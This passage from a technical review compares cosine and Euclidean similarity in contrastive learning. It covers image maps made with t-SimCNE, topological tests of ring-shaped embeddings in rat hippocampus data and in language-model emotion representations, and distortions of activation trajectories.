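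Rusak and colleagues got mixed results on photographs. The true hidden variables of photographs are unknown, so they tested whether a linear classifier could tell which alterations, such as a change of brightness, an image had undergone, with chance accuracy at 50%.

| Data and training | Detecting alterations | Classifying images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, InfoNCE | 57.7% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10, AnInfoNCE | 80.5% | 88.4% |
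| CIFAR-10, AnInfoNCE without scaling to length one | 91.2% | 83.2% |
| ImageNet, InfoNCE | 74.4% | 68.2% |
| ImageNet, AnInfoNCE | 79.3% | 59.0% |

The third row comes close to swapping cosine for Euclidean similarity, because it removes the unit-length constraint and keeps the weighted squared distance. The embedding retained more information about the alterations, but classification got worse. These scores come from an earlier layer than the one the theory describes, but on CIFAR-10, switching from InfoNCE to AnInfoNCE produced the same large gain in detecting alterations at the final layer.

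Rusak and colleagues attribute the trade-off between recovering hidden variables and classifying accurately to how the pairs were made. On computer-generated images with known hidden variables, they compared the usual image alterations with pairs made by changing the hidden variables directly. With alterations, AnInfoNCE raised a nonlinear recovery score from 0.51 to 0.65 but lowered classification accuracy from 100% to 84%. With direct changes, recovery rose from 0.24 to 0.94 and accuracy stayed at 100%. They also found that alterations can produce a two-peaked distribution of positives, which neither a normal nor a von Mises–Fisher distribution can describe.

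### A variable that returns to its average

Many quantities that change over time cluster around an average and tend to return to it. Suppose a hidden variable has mean 0 and variance 1, and its values at successive steps follow a joint normal distribution with correlation 0.9. Given an anchor x, the positive is normal with mean 0.9x and variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The negatives are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Dividing the two densities and taking the logarithm gives

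log ratio = 4.74xy − 2.13x² − 2.13y² + 0.83

Now suppose a single encoder multiplies the variable by a constant, and the loss uses squared distance. The similarity divided by the temperature is

−c(x − y)² = 2c xy − c x² − c y²

where c combines the encoder's scale and the temperature. C(x) can absorb any mismatch in the x² term. The xy term requires c = 2.37, but the y² term requires c = 2.13, so no value of c fits both. The second value is always the first times the correlation, so the mismatch disappears as the correlation approaches 1.

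For an anchor at 1, positives are centred on 0.9, but the ratio of positive to negative density peaks at 1.11. Negatives become rarer away from zero, so a candidate slightly further out than 0.9 is more likely to be a positive. Squared distance with a shared encoder always gives the highest score to a candidate identical to the anchor, so its score peaks at 1 instead of 1.11.

A more complicated shared encoder can't remove the mismatch completely. Swapping x and y changes neither the log ratio nor the similarity, so C must be a constant, and pairs with different log ratios need different similarities. Two values of 0 are 2.3 times as likely in a positive pair as in a negative one, and two values of 2 are 15 times as likely. But a shared encoder gives equal values the same embedding, so squared distance scores both pairs 0 and cosine similarity scores both 1.

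In this example the mismatch raises the loss only slightly. With unlimited negatives, and after subtracting the logarithm of their number, the lowest possible loss is −0.830. The best encoder of the simple kind above reaches −0.813, about 2% short. With a correlation of 0.5, the lowest possible loss is −0.144 and the best such encoder reaches −0.123, 15% short.

Eysenbach, Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Inference via Interpolation*, use a form of squared distance that can repair the mismatch. They apply an additional linear map A to the anchor's embedding but not to the candidate's. Here A is a single number, and the similarity becomes

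−c(Ax − y)² = 2cA xy − cA² x² − c y²

Now c = 2.13 fits the y² term and A = 1.11 fits the xy term. The peak for an anchor at 1 moves to 1.11, the correct position. The x² coefficient is −2.63 instead of −2.13, and C(x) makes up the 0.5x² difference.

Eysenbach and colleagues introduced the map for a broader reason. A shared encoder gives a pair the same score in either order, so it can't represent that climbing a mountain is harder than sledding down it. Cosine similarity has the same limitation. If a hidden angle advances by 30 degrees at every step, a shared encoder can't distinguish the next position from the previous one. Schneider and colleagues show that two separate encoders can represent this rotation.

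If the embedding itself follows a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance V in every direction, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the positive's embedding is also normal, with mean

V/(V + 1) · A · (the anchor's embedding)

At their temperature of 2, V is 4.26 in the example, and 0.81 × 1.11 gives the correct factor of 0.9. The same model justifies their method of interpolating between two points on a trajectory.

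They train with a symmetrised loss, though, which also requires the encoder to pick out the right anchor for each positive. The repair above needs C to depend on the anchor, and they note that the symmetrised loss removes this dependence. If C is constant, no pair of encoders can match the ratio exactly under squared distance, because the log ratio has no upper limit and the similarity can't exceed zero. Their formula for the mean needs only the ordinary one-way loss.

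Two separate encoders with an unnormalised dot product can match the ratio even under the symmetrised loss. Schneider and colleagues use an extra output for the term that depends only on the candidate, and a second extra output can do the same for the anchor. In the example, the anchor's vector would be (2.18x, 1, −2.13x²) and the candidate's (2.18y, −2.13y², 1). Their dot product is the log ratio without its constant, but this similarity has no upper bound.

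## What changes in a two- or three-dimensional map?

The theorems about recovering hidden variables assume one output for each variable. A map for people to look at has only two or three outputs, while photographs vary in many more ways, so the map must lose some of the structure. Böhm and colleagues compared cosine and Euclidean training with this few outputs when they developed t-SimCNE, a method for mapping image collections.

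With two outputs, cosine similarity compares points on a circle, where each cluster has only two neighbours, so cats can't sit next to dogs, deer and horses at once. Hu and colleagues trained SimCLR with two outputs on CIFAR-10 and predicted each test image's class from its nearest neighbours in the embedding. They got 24.8% right, compared with 10% for guessing.

Böhm and colleagues stopped scaling SimCLR's outputs to length one and replaced its Gaussian kernel with the Cauchy kernel. The loss for an anchor z with positive z⁺ and candidates cₖ, one of which is the positive, becomes

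L = log(1 + ‖z − z⁺‖²) + log Σₖ 1/(1 + ‖z − cₖ‖²)

They call this the Euclidean loss, and "Euclidean" refers to it in the results below. The loss has no temperature setting, because the encoder can learn the scale of the map.

### Accuracy with few outputs

Böhm and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Their encoder was a ResNet18, a standard image network that turns each photograph into 512 numbers, followed by a small network that reduces these to 128, three or two outputs. They trained each version three times, in batches of 1,024 images. Their main measure was how often a test image's 15 nearest neighbours in the output correctly predicted its class. They also trained a linear classifier on the ResNet18's 512 numbers.

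| Training | Outputs | CIFAR-10, output | CIFAR-10, earlier layer | CIFAR-100, output | CIFAR-100, earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 128 | 91.1% | 93.1% | 58.0% | 66.7% |
| Euclidean | 128 | 90.1% | 90.7% | 54.5% | 59.5% |
| Cosine | 3 | 74.0% | 87.6% | 15.7% | 52.4% |
| Euclidean | 2 | 80.0% | 84.6% | 33.2% | 49.4% |
| Cosine at 128, then Euclidean | 2 | 90.1% | 93.0% | 46.7% | 65.1% |
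| Euclidean at 128, then Euclidean | 2 | 89.4% | 90.6% | 51.1% | 59.3% |

With 128 outputs, the cosine encoder scores slightly higher than the Euclidean one. With three outputs for cosine and two for Euclidean, the Euclidean encoder scores 6 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points higher on CIFAR-100. The comparison is fair because the surface of a sphere has two dimensions, as a plane does. In the earlier layer, cosine scores higher even with this few outputs.

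The 80.0% in the fourth row is due more to a training problem than to a lack of room in the plane. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 1,000 raised it to 87.0% but took almost three days, and pretraining worked better. Böhm and colleagues trained the network with 128 outputs for 1,000 epochs, then swapped in a new two-output layer with random weights. They trained that layer alone for 50 epochs and the whole network for another 450. A shorter schedule totaling 1,000 epochs still reached 88.3%.

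They didn't try the same schedule with three cosine outputs, so the 74.0% may also understate what is possible on a sphere. The fair comparison is therefore with 80.0%, not 89% or 90%.

The pretrained maps showed structure that the class labels don't contain. Bird images formed separate groups for heads, small birds and large running birds such as ostriches. One unusually dense stripe consisted of 163 near-identical pictures of the same three cars, while an earlier search for duplicates had found 55 in the car class. On CIFAR-100, flatfish images appeared among images of people because many of the flatfish photographs show anglers holding their catch. The arrangement of the clusters differed between runs, so a cluster's position means less than which images it contains.

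### Better features but a worse map

The last two rows of the table differ only in the pretraining loss. On CIFAR-10, the two maps were about equally accurate, but the one with Euclidean pretraining had crisper, better separated clusters and a lower final loss (2.7 compared with 3.2). The losses are comparable because both networks finished training with the same loss function and the same number of outputs. On CIFAR-100, the map was 4.4 points more accurate with Euclidean pretraining, but the earlier layer was 5.8 points more accurate with cosine pretraining.

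Böhm and colleagues suggest that norms may explain the difference between the maps. Typical norms differed strongly between classes after Euclidean training with 128 outputs, but they saw no such structure after cosine training. Tripling the input to a linear layer triples its output, apart from any constant shift, so the layer roughly preserves differences in length. Classes with different norms therefore tend to land at different distances from the origin, even when the new layer's weights are still random. The Euclidean network did produce a reasonable map before any fine-tuning.

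Draganov and colleagues found a link between norm and familiarity when they compared individual images and classes of unequal size. The classes of CIFAR-10 are equally large, so the absence of visible structure under cosine doesn't contradict that link. The class differences under Euclidean training show that the classes occupy different places, but not that the class with the longest vectors is the most unusual, because a Euclidean loss doesn't fix the origin.

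The map may also be crisper because the network with Euclidean pretraining had already spent 1,000 epochs on the loss used for fine-tuning, while the other network had to switch losses. The final stage started at a thousandth of the original learning rate, which left little opportunity to adapt. Rescaling the Euclidean network's 128-dimensional outputs to equal length before attaching the new layer would help show how much the norms matter.

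Cosine can give better features but a worse map because the linear classifier tests whether flat cuts through 512 dimensions can separate the classes, while the map's accuracy depends on how much of that separation remains in two dimensions. On CIFAR-100, the cosine network contained information that the fine-tuned map didn't show. When Böhm and colleagues instead applied t-SNE to the earlier layer of an ordinary cosine encoder, the two-dimensional map was 57% accurate, better than either t-SimCNE map.

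So a model trained with cosine similarity can still yield a good flat map if another method projects its embeddings to two dimensions. Böhm and colleagues still prefer t-SimCNE because it trains an encoder that can place new images, whereas t-SNE only arranges a fixed set. They also found outliers and subgroups easier to see in t-SimCNE's maps.

### Constraint, kernel or temperature?

Böhm and colleagues report no results for a Gaussian kernel in the plane or a Cauchy kernel on the sphere, and both would also be needed to separate the effect of the constraint from that of the kernel.

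The temperature may matter as well. The experiment with the three-output sphere kept SimCLR's usual value of 0.5. If 100 classes spread evenly over that sphere, neighbouring classes are at most 0.38 apart, so an image from a neighbouring class gets at least 87% of the weight of one lying exactly on the anchor. The loss then does little to push the two classes apart. With ten classes, the distance can be 1.09 and the weight falls to 30%, which fits the much worse result on CIFAR-100. At a temperature of 0.05, the weight for 100 classes would be 24%, so a lower temperature might avoid some of the damage while still using the sphere.

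Böhm, Keute and colleagues (2025) show how strong this effect can be in *Node Embeddings via Neighbor Embeddings*, although they used cosine similarity in 128 dimensions. They embedded an artificial network of 80,000 linked points in ten groups. At a temperature of 0.5, the groups separated almost perfectly, but fewer than 1% of a point's linked neighbours remained among its nearest neighbours, compared with 78% at a temperature of 0.05. Their two-dimensional maps used the Cauchy kernel, which depends on Euclidean distance, so they didn't compare cosine and Euclidean similarity in the same number of dimensions.

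Hu and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence with a simulation of five clusters. The data were already two-dimensional, so crowding wasn't an issue. Cosine training always arranged the clusters as a regular pentagon, wherever they lay in the data. Training with plain negative distance and no scaling to length one produced an embedding that showed one cluster far from the others. When they shifted all the data by one unit along each axis, a linear classifier scored 48.4% on the cosine embedding and 100% on the unscaled one. Switching from cosine to plain negative distance involved no heavy-tailed kernel, so removing the sphere can matter by itself, at least in a simple case.

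They also compared t-distribution kernels with one, five and ten degrees of freedom within t-SimCLR. One degree of freedom gives the Cauchy distribution, and higher numbers are closer to the Gaussian. The Cauchy did best with up to eight output dimensions. With 16 or more, five and ten degrees of freedom performed about equally well. The heavy tail therefore helps in low-dimensional embeddings even when the constraint stays the same.

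With two output dimensions, t-SimCLR reached 56.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 24.8% for cosine similarity. Böhm and colleagues cite that result as much worse than their own 89%, but the scores aren't directly comparable. Hu and colleagues trained t-SimCLR for 200 epochs, and their stated procedure finds neighbours by cosine similarity. If they also used that procedure on the two-dimensional map, the score depended only on each point's angle and ignored its distance from the origin.

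t-SimCLR's advantage over SimCLR shrank as the number of outputs grew, but with 128 outputs it still scored 83.9% to SimCLR's 80.8%. With only eight outputs, t-SimCLR reached 81.7%. In runs of 1,000 epochs, t-SimCLR scored 88.8% and SimCLR 87.2%. The same change was tested on MoCo-v2, another contrastive image method, trained on ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, from 67.5% to 67.0%, but after further training, average accuracy on nine other image collections rose from 75.4% to 77.8%.

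Crowding can also be reduced without changing the kernel. InfoNCE uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can grow without limit, to penalise the mismatch between the softmax and the true pairs. *Beyond I-Con* (Shone, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced this divergence with bounded measures in stochastic neighbour embedding, keeping its Gaussian kernel. On CIFAR-10, this separated clusters that had overlapped heavily, though the team judged the maps by eye.

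### Medical images

*Self-supervised Visualisation of Medical Image Datasets* (Nwabufo, Böhm and colleagues, 2024) applied t-SimCNE to images of blood cells, skin lesions and tissue slides. It compared the results with t-SNE maps made from an earlier layer of a SimCLR encoder trained with cosine similarity. It reported both nearest-neighbour accuracy and the silhouette score, which measures how far apart the classes are. For each image, let w be its average distance to the other images in its class and b its average distance to images in the closest other class. The image's score is (b − w) divided by the larger of b and w. It is 0.5 when b is twice w and 0.9 when b is ten times w, but nearest-neighbour accuracy can be the same in both cases.

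The results below are for encoders that treated quarter-turn rotations and mirror images of a picture as positives.

| Images | Accuracy, t-SimCNE | Accuracy, SimCLR + t-SNE | Silhouette, t-SimCNE | Silhouette, SimCLR + t-SNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia blood cells | 94.4% | 95.9% | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Healthy blood cells | 93.0% | 95.8% | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Skin lesions | 77.5% | 80.8% | 0.11 | 0.14 |
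| Bowel cancer tissue | 98.0% | 98.4% | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Breast cancer tissue | 93.1% | 96.4% | 0.05 | 0.13 |

SimCLR followed by t-SNE was more accurate than t-SimCNE on all five collections, but t-SimCNE left wider gaps between classes on three of them. The low silhouette score for breast tissue is misleading, according to Nwabufo and colleagues, because the map also separated types of tissue within each class. No method did well on skin lesions, where even t-SNE on the raw pixels reached 78.0%. Nwabufo and colleagues suggest that the images were too small or too few.

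Both methods produce a two-dimensional map with a Cauchy kernel, because t-SNE also uses one. The table therefore compares training a map directly with flattening a finished embedding, and doesn't isolate the effect of changing the similarity measure.

The choice of positives often mattered more. On the leukaemia images, adding rotations by any angle raised t-SimCNE's accuracy from 86.3% to 95.1% and its silhouette from 0.13 to 0.52. Blood cells can lie at any angle, but the objects in CIFAR-10, such as horses, are normally upright. Adding quarter turns and vertical flips on that dataset lowered the accuracy from 89% to 76%.

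### Successors in 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the swap with two or three output dimensions while holding the kernel fixed. Newer methods mostly assume a flat map. *CosMAP* (2026), for example, which is intended for biological data, uses cosine similarity by default to decide which data points are neighbours, a separate choice from how to measure distance on the map. It uses these neighbours as positives instead of altered images. *UniCon* (2026) compared kernels with the embeddings kept on the sphere and reports CIFAR-10 accuracy ranging from 11% to 63%. That method uses kernels differently and doesn't make maps, but the result is a reason not to credit every gain to the spherical constraint.

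The closest successor to t-SimCNE is *TRACE*, a method for neural recordings. Schmors, Gonschorek and colleagues (2025) used it to map the responses of 71,021 nerve endings in the brains of mice watching simple light patterns. The mice saw each pattern many times, so TRACE forms a positive pair by averaging the same nerve ending's response over two different sets of repetitions. Like t-SimCNE, it uses a two-dimensional output and the Cauchy kernel.

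Schmors and colleagues compared TRACE with CEED, a cosine method with five outputs, which they reduced to two by keeping the directions of greatest variance. The reduced CEED map had a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 60.7% for four types of response. Training a two-output Cauchy map directly, with positives still made in CEED's way, raised accuracy to 64.0%. Switching to TRACE's positives raised it to 69.7%. The first step changed the constraint, kernel and number of outputs together and added 3.3 points, less than the 5.7 points from changing the positives alone.

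## Is a ring in the map a discovery or a product of the loss?

A reader can check the clusters in a map against class labels. Rings are harder to judge, because cosine similarity with two outputs puts every embedding on a circle, whatever the data. Two studies report rings in embeddings of length one, one in the brain activity of rats and the other in language models' representations of emotions. Both used more than two outputs, so cosine similarity alone didn't force the embeddings onto a circle, but the training could still have produced the rings in other ways.

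### Counting loops with growing balls

Betti numbers count a shape's pieces, loops and hollows, in that order. They are (1,1,0) for a circle, (1,0,1) for the surface of a ball, and (1,0,0) for a line segment or a filled disc. An embedding is a finite set of points, so a thousand points would count as a thousand separate pieces. Persistent cohomology avoids this by placing a ball on every point and growing all the balls at the same rate.

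Twelve points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 are each 0.52 from their neighbours, so balls centred on the points first touch at a radius of 0.26. The twelve pieces then merge into one and a loop appears. The loop lasts until the balls reach the centre of the circle, at a radius of 1, and fill the hole. Between those two radii, the Betti numbers are (1,1,0).

Noise produces loops too, but they don't last. Four stray points at the corners of a square with sides of 0.1 form a loop that appears at a radius of 0.05 and is filled in at 0.07. Researchers therefore record the radii at which each feature appears and disappears, and count only features that last longer than a threshold they choose.

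Cohomology gives the same loop counts as the better-known homology, but it also helps locate the loops. The software guide *Cohomology Persistence* explains that every one-dimensional cocycle, the algebraic object that records a loop, corresponds to a map from the shape to a circle. This map gives each point of the embedding an angle, called its circular coordinate, which researchers can compare with something they measured, such as an animal's position.

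The Betti numbers mean little without a default for comparison. With three cosine outputs, an evenly covered sphere has (1,0,1). With two, even coverage gives (1,1,0), so a ring in the map is weak evidence of a ring in the data. Data that vary along a line can also look like a ring when there are two outputs. If the encoder spreads the line around the circle and leaves a gap of 30 degrees between its ends, the balls close that gap at a radius of 0.26, as in the example. In flat space, a featureless cloud has (1,0,0) with any number of outputs, so a ring in a two-output Euclidean map is more informative than one in a two-output cosine map.

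### The rat on the linear track

Schneider and colleagues tested CEBRA on recordings from four rats that ran back and forth along a straight track 1.6 metres long, with water at each end. The electrodes recorded 48 to 120 neurons per rat in the hippocampus, a brain region with many place cells, which fire when the animal is at a particular spot. The encoder took in 250 milliseconds of activity at a time and produced embeddings of length one.

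When a rat runs along a straight track, its hippocampal activity depends on its direction as well as its position. The outward and return journeys can therefore take different routes through the embedding and meet where the rat turns around, which makes a ring rather than the line segment the track's shape suggests. *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis* (Schneider, Lee and Mathis, 2022 preprint) found that position had to be combined with direction or velocity to reach the lowest loss.

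The labelled version of CEBRA uses both position and direction to choose positives. According to the supplement by Schneider and colleagues, the method takes a change in position that the rat made over a short interval and adds it to the anchor's position. Among the moments when the rat was running in the same direction, the positive is the one that best matches the result. These labels describe two separate segments, one for each direction, rather than a ring, because moments on either side of a turn never form a positive pair. Similar neural activity before and after the turn could join the segments' ends, but the ends could also simply land near each other on the sphere.

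For the topological test, Schneider and colleagues took 1,000 random points from a labelled embedding. They also trained 500 more encoders on shuffled labels, which breaks the link between neural activity and behaviour. They counted a feature in the real embedding only if its lifespan exceeded the longest for that type of feature in any shuffled embedding. The real embedding had Betti numbers (1,1,0), a ring, while shuffling gave (1,0,1), an evenly covered sphere.

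The loop is the informative part of that result. The shuffled runs cover the sphere evenly and so enclose a large hollow. This sets a high threshold for hollows, which makes the final 0 in (1,1,0) easy to obtain. The shuffled runs contain no comparably large loop, so the 1 in the middle is harder to get by chance.

CEBRA's loss doesn't require an even sphere when labels and activity are unrelated, although the preprint describes that as the embedding CEBRA will learn. In that case, with three outputs and a temperature of 1, an evenly covered sphere has a loss about 0.16 higher than an embedding collapsed to a single point. The 2023 paper acknowledges the collapsed solution and says training typically avoids it because the points start out scattered at random. The (1,0,1) default is therefore something Schneider and colleagues observed in trained encoders, and another network or training schedule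 might have a different default.

They repeated the analysis with 8, 16, 32 and 64 outputs. At every size the ring remained, and its circular coordinates matched the rat's position and direction. This rules out the explanation that the data formed a loop because three outputs left too little room. However, the test may be easier to pass in larger embeddings. Points scattered evenly over the sphere in 64 dimensions are nearly all the same distance apart, about 1.41 with a standard deviation of 0.09, so loops among them fill soon after they form. If the shuffled embeddings look like this, the threshold is low and even a weak loop can exceed it.

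### What the shuffled labels rule out

Shuffling the labels also made it much harder to decode the rat's position, that is, to predict it from the embedding. The median error was 5.8 cm with the real labels and 44.7 cm with shuffled ones. If the rat's positions were evenly spread along the track, always guessing the middle would give a median error of 40 cm. So the neurons carry information about position, and the encoder can't produce an accurate map from labels unrelated to the activity.

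A ring can pass the shuffling test even if the activity doesn't form one by itself. Suppose the neurons encoded position but not direction, so that their activity formed a line segment. A researcher could label each position with an angle, from 0 degrees at one end of the track to 360 at the other, and use moments with similar angles as positives. The two ends would then count as the same place, and the encoder would bend the line until they met. The labels would have created this ring, but it would still pass the test because shuffling the angles would destroy it.

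Training without labels is a better check on this. In CEBRA's time-only version, the positive is a moment a fixed interval away from the anchor, so training doesn't use the rat's position. Schneider and colleagues report a ring here too, which is the best evidence that the ring reflects the neural activity. The evidence for this ring is less detailed, though, because they describe the topological method and compare output sizes only for the labelled version.

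The preprint shows that temperature, varied from 0.1 to 3.21, has a large effect on how the embeddings look, but the labelled topological analysis used only a temperature of 1. A ring would be more convincing if it had the same Betti numbers at several temperatures.

### Was the ring tested with Euclidean similarity?

Schneider and colleagues report using CEBRA's squared-distance option in two analyses, one of synthetic data and one of the rat's behavioural data alone. They kept the default cosine setting for the rat's neural data and used those embeddings in the topological analysis. They describe no Euclidean version of the ring in the methods or the supplement.

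Schneider and colleagues did swap the similarity function on a different dataset. It contains recordings from a monkey's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and body position, made while the monkey moved its hand in eight directions. They plotted the labelled embeddings from cosine training next to embeddings of unrestricted length from squared-distance training. This shows that the swap is practical on neural recordings, but they didn't count loops in either embedding.

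Making the same swap on the rat data would require little more than changing the settings. Two Euclidean outputs would be the closest match to three cosine outputs, and a ring can fit in either space. Cosine is still a common choice for these recordings. For example, the tutorial *CEBRA Best Practices with iTuna* uses cosine distance and three outputs in a time-only model for the rat data.

### Emotions on a circle

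Psychologists often arrange emotions in a circle, following a model that James Russell published in 1980. One axis is valence, or how pleasant an emotion is, and the other is arousal, or how energetic it is. Similar emotions are neighbours and opposite emotions face each other. In *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?*, Yamauchi and Aizawa tried to build this circle into the embeddings of language models. They placed twelve emotions at 30-degree intervals, with love opposite disgust and trust opposite fear.

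They added one new block of layers, called a head, to each of six pretrained models. The ordinary head lets its internal vectors take any length. The spherical head, based on a design called nGPT, keeps its internal vectors and its weights at length one throughout. They trained both types of head with three losses:

- SINCERE is a supervised form of InfoNCE that treats all other emotions equally as negatives.
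- SoftCSE weights each negative by its place on Russell's circle. With one negative from each of the other eleven emotions, an adjacent emotion gets a weight of 0.12 and the opposite one 1.83, so neighbours repel each other much less.
- CircularCSE drops the softmax. It takes the target angle Δθ between two emotions on the circle and penalises the squared difference between cos Δθ and the cosine similarity of the two embeddings.

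The third loss leaves almost nothing to discover. For two emotions at angles a and b,

cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b

which is the dot product of the points (cos a, sin a) and (cos b, sin b) on an ordinary circle. Vectors with the same dot products have the same arrangement, apart from rotations and reflections. CircularCSE can therefore reach zero only if the embedding is a flat circle, even with the 4,096 outputs of the largest models.

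SINCERE has no such target. Its ideal arrangement is the regular simplex from earlier, with all twelve emotions about 95 degrees apart and no circular order. Both losses operate on the same sphere, so comparing them shows whether the sphere alone produces the circle.

Yamauchi and Aizawa measured clustering with V-Measure, which is 1 when automatically found clusters match the emotion labels perfectly. They measured circular order by correlating the distances between emotions in the embedding with distances derived from the psychological model. The table gives averages over four datasets for three of the six models.

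| Loss | Head | mE5, clustering | mE5, order | Qwen3, clustering | Qwen3, order | Llama, clustering | Llama, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained) | – | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| SINCERE | Ordinary | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| SINCERE | Spherical | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| SoftCSE | Ordinary | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
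| SoftCSE | Spherical | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| CircularCSE | Ordinary | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| CircularCSE | Spherical | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.71 |

The target angles in CircularCSE produced the circle. With mE5, changing the loss from SINCERE to CircularCSE raised the order score by 0.44 under the ordinary head and 0.54 under the spherical one. Changing the head under CircularCSE barely changed the order score in any of the three models. With spherical heads for all three losses, plots of the mE5 embeddings showed a clear circle for CircularCSE but separate clusters in no obvious order for SINCERE and SoftCSE.

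The choice of head mattered more when the loss didn't specify the order. With Qwen3, the spherical head raised SINCERE's order score from 0.31 to 0.55. But this doesn't measure the effect of changing the similarity measure, because Yamauchi and Aizawa scaled the final embeddings to length one for both heads. The loss therefore compared only directions in every row of the table, and the heads differed only in what they did before that scaling. Yamauchi and Aizawa say they compare Euclidean and spherical spaces, but this is true only of the vectors inside the head.

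The order score is also a poor test for a circle. Its psychological distance is the number of steps between two emotions plus a penalty of 4 if one is positive and the other negative, or 2 if only one is neutral. If surprise and calmness are the neutral emotions, a perfect circle scores about 0.9. An arrangement with no circle scores about the same if all the positive emotions are at one point, all the negative ones are at the opposite point and the neutral ones are at a single point halfway between. The pretrained scores of 0.57 and 0.52 may therefore reflect little more than a division between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. Betti numbers would distinguish the circle from the three points.

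Imposing the circle made the emotions harder to separate. Neighbouring emotions on a circle of twelve are 30 degrees apart, whereas SINCERE tends to place different emotions about 90 degrees apart. When there were few emotions, CircularCSE performed comparably, but it fell behind as their number grew. It also kept its accuracy when Yamauchi and Aizawa reduced the embeddings to a few dimensions, as expected for an embedding that already lies close to a plane.

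One of their plots comes closer to showing a discovery. They trained Qwen3's spherical head on twelve emotions, then embedded texts for all 38 emotions in one dataset. CircularCSE put the 26 new emotions in generally plausible places, although the loss had assigned them no angles. But they judged this by eye, and the pretrained model may already have placed texts for similar emotions close together.

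### Circles without a circular target

Other studies have looked for the emotion circle without training an encoder to produce it. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) computed a steering vector for each emotion, defined as a difference between average activations on text passages, and found a circular arrangement when it projected these vectors onto two axes. It chose the axes by fitting directions to predict the model's own valence and arousal ratings of 27 emotion words. The fitted values correlated with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. A plot on these axes therefore largely reproduces a plot of the ratings, and a circle in the ratings would reappear in the projection.

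*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) examined 171 emotion words in a Gemma model. Energetic negative words such as "outraged" were in the upper left of its map, and calm positive ones such as "compassionate" were in the lower right. Both a filled disc and a ring would have words in all four corners, so only an empty centre would show that the shape is a ring.

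The same study shows how the choice of inputs can shape a map. Of the 171 words, 93 fell on the negative side, which could have been a bias in the model. But independent human ratings, available for 161 of the words, predicted 101 on the negative side, compared with 88 in the model's map, so the study attributes the imbalance to the word list. A list without calm or neutral words could likewise open a gap in a map.

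### Controls for an imposed shape

The controls below test different explanations for a ring, so passing one doesn't make up for skipping another.

| Control | Rat hippocampus | Emotion circle |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels | Yes, the ring disappeared | No |
| Remove the labels or target angles | Yes, a ring remained with time-only training | Yes, SINCERE gave no clear circle |
| Add outputs | Yes, the ring remained from 3 to 64 | No, each model's size was fixed |
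| Swap the similarity | No, only on the monkey data | No, all final embeddings had length one |
| Use synthetic data of known shape | Only an open curve, with squared distance | No |

The most useful missing control for the emotion circle is to shuffle the order of the emotions around it. CircularCSE could then place love next to disgust, and its ideal solution would still be a perfect circle. If the trained models fitted random orders as well as Russell's, the circle would be no evidence about emotions. If they fitted Russell's order much better, the difference would measure how far the texts support it. Yamauchi and Aizawa expect similar results from other psychological models with two or three dimensions, because they think the number of dimensions explains their findings.

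*Topological Information Retrieval with Dilation-Invariant Bottleneck Comparative Measures* (2021) compared straight-line distance and cosine similarity on finished Euclidean embeddings of two datasets. Apart from scale, the lifespans of pieces, loops and hollows followed similar patterns under both measures, which suggests that the shape of those embeddings doesn't depend much on how one measures them. But the points stayed where the original training had put them, so the comparison can't show whether cosine training would have produced the same shape. Testing that requires changing the similarity used in training.

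Synthetic data can test the whole procedure, because the right answer is known in advance. Schneider and colleagues generated the activity of 100 artificial neurons from points scattered around a wavy line, and CEBRA recovered the points better than the other methods they tried. But that line is open, with Betti numbers (1,0,0), and they used Euclidean similarity, so the test provides little evidence about whether cosine training creates false rings.

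*Evaluating state space discovery by persistent cohomology in the spatial representation system* (2021) simulated recordings from several types of navigational neuron whose activity has a known topology. It varied the size of the dataset, the neurons' spatial tuning and the noise to find when persistent cohomology recovers the correct shape. This tests the loop-counting step, but a contrastive encoder could still distort the shape beforehand.

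A suitable test for the rat ring would simulate neurons that respond to position on a straight track but not to direction, then train CEBRA on them with cosine similarity and three outputs. The correct shape for these neurons is a line segment, so any lasting loop would come from the method.

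## How does the choice shape trajectories of language-model activations?

A trajectory is an ordered series of points, so a map of it can distort its speed and turns as well as its shape. Suppose a point moves a distance of 0.2 in a straight line, from (−0.1, 0.01) to (0.1, 0.01), in 20 equal steps. Scaling every position to length one turns the line into an arc of 169 degrees. The first step turns the vector by only 0.6 degrees, while each of the two middle steps, where the line passes the origin, turns it by 45 degrees. The point therefore seems to stay near one side of the circle, jump across, and stay near the other side.

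If a line passes the origin at distance h, a point at distance s from the closest approach turns by

h / (h² + s²)

radians per unit travelled. Moving the same line one unit further from the origin makes all 20 steps turn by nearly the same angle, so the apparent pauses depend on where the origin is. A path that leads straight away from the origin shrinks to a single point.

An encoder trained with cosine similarity learns the directions itself rather than bending a flat path, and a large turn between neighbouring sentences raises the loss if those sentences are a positive pair. False jumps are therefore more likely when someone scales a Euclidean encoder's outputs to length one, or when the inputs differ from the training data.

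A path also has less room on a closed sphere than in flat space. A path that turns by 10 degrees per step along a great circle returns to its start after 36 steps, even if the loss treats the first and last steps as negatives. More output dimensions let the path turn in other directions.

These distortions matter when fitting linear rules to a path. A single linear rule, adding the same vector at every step, produces the straight line above. After scaling, no single linear rule exactly reproduces the slow ends and fast middle. A model that switches between several rules would fit better, but it might divide a movement with only one state into two or three.

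### Filling in a path between two points

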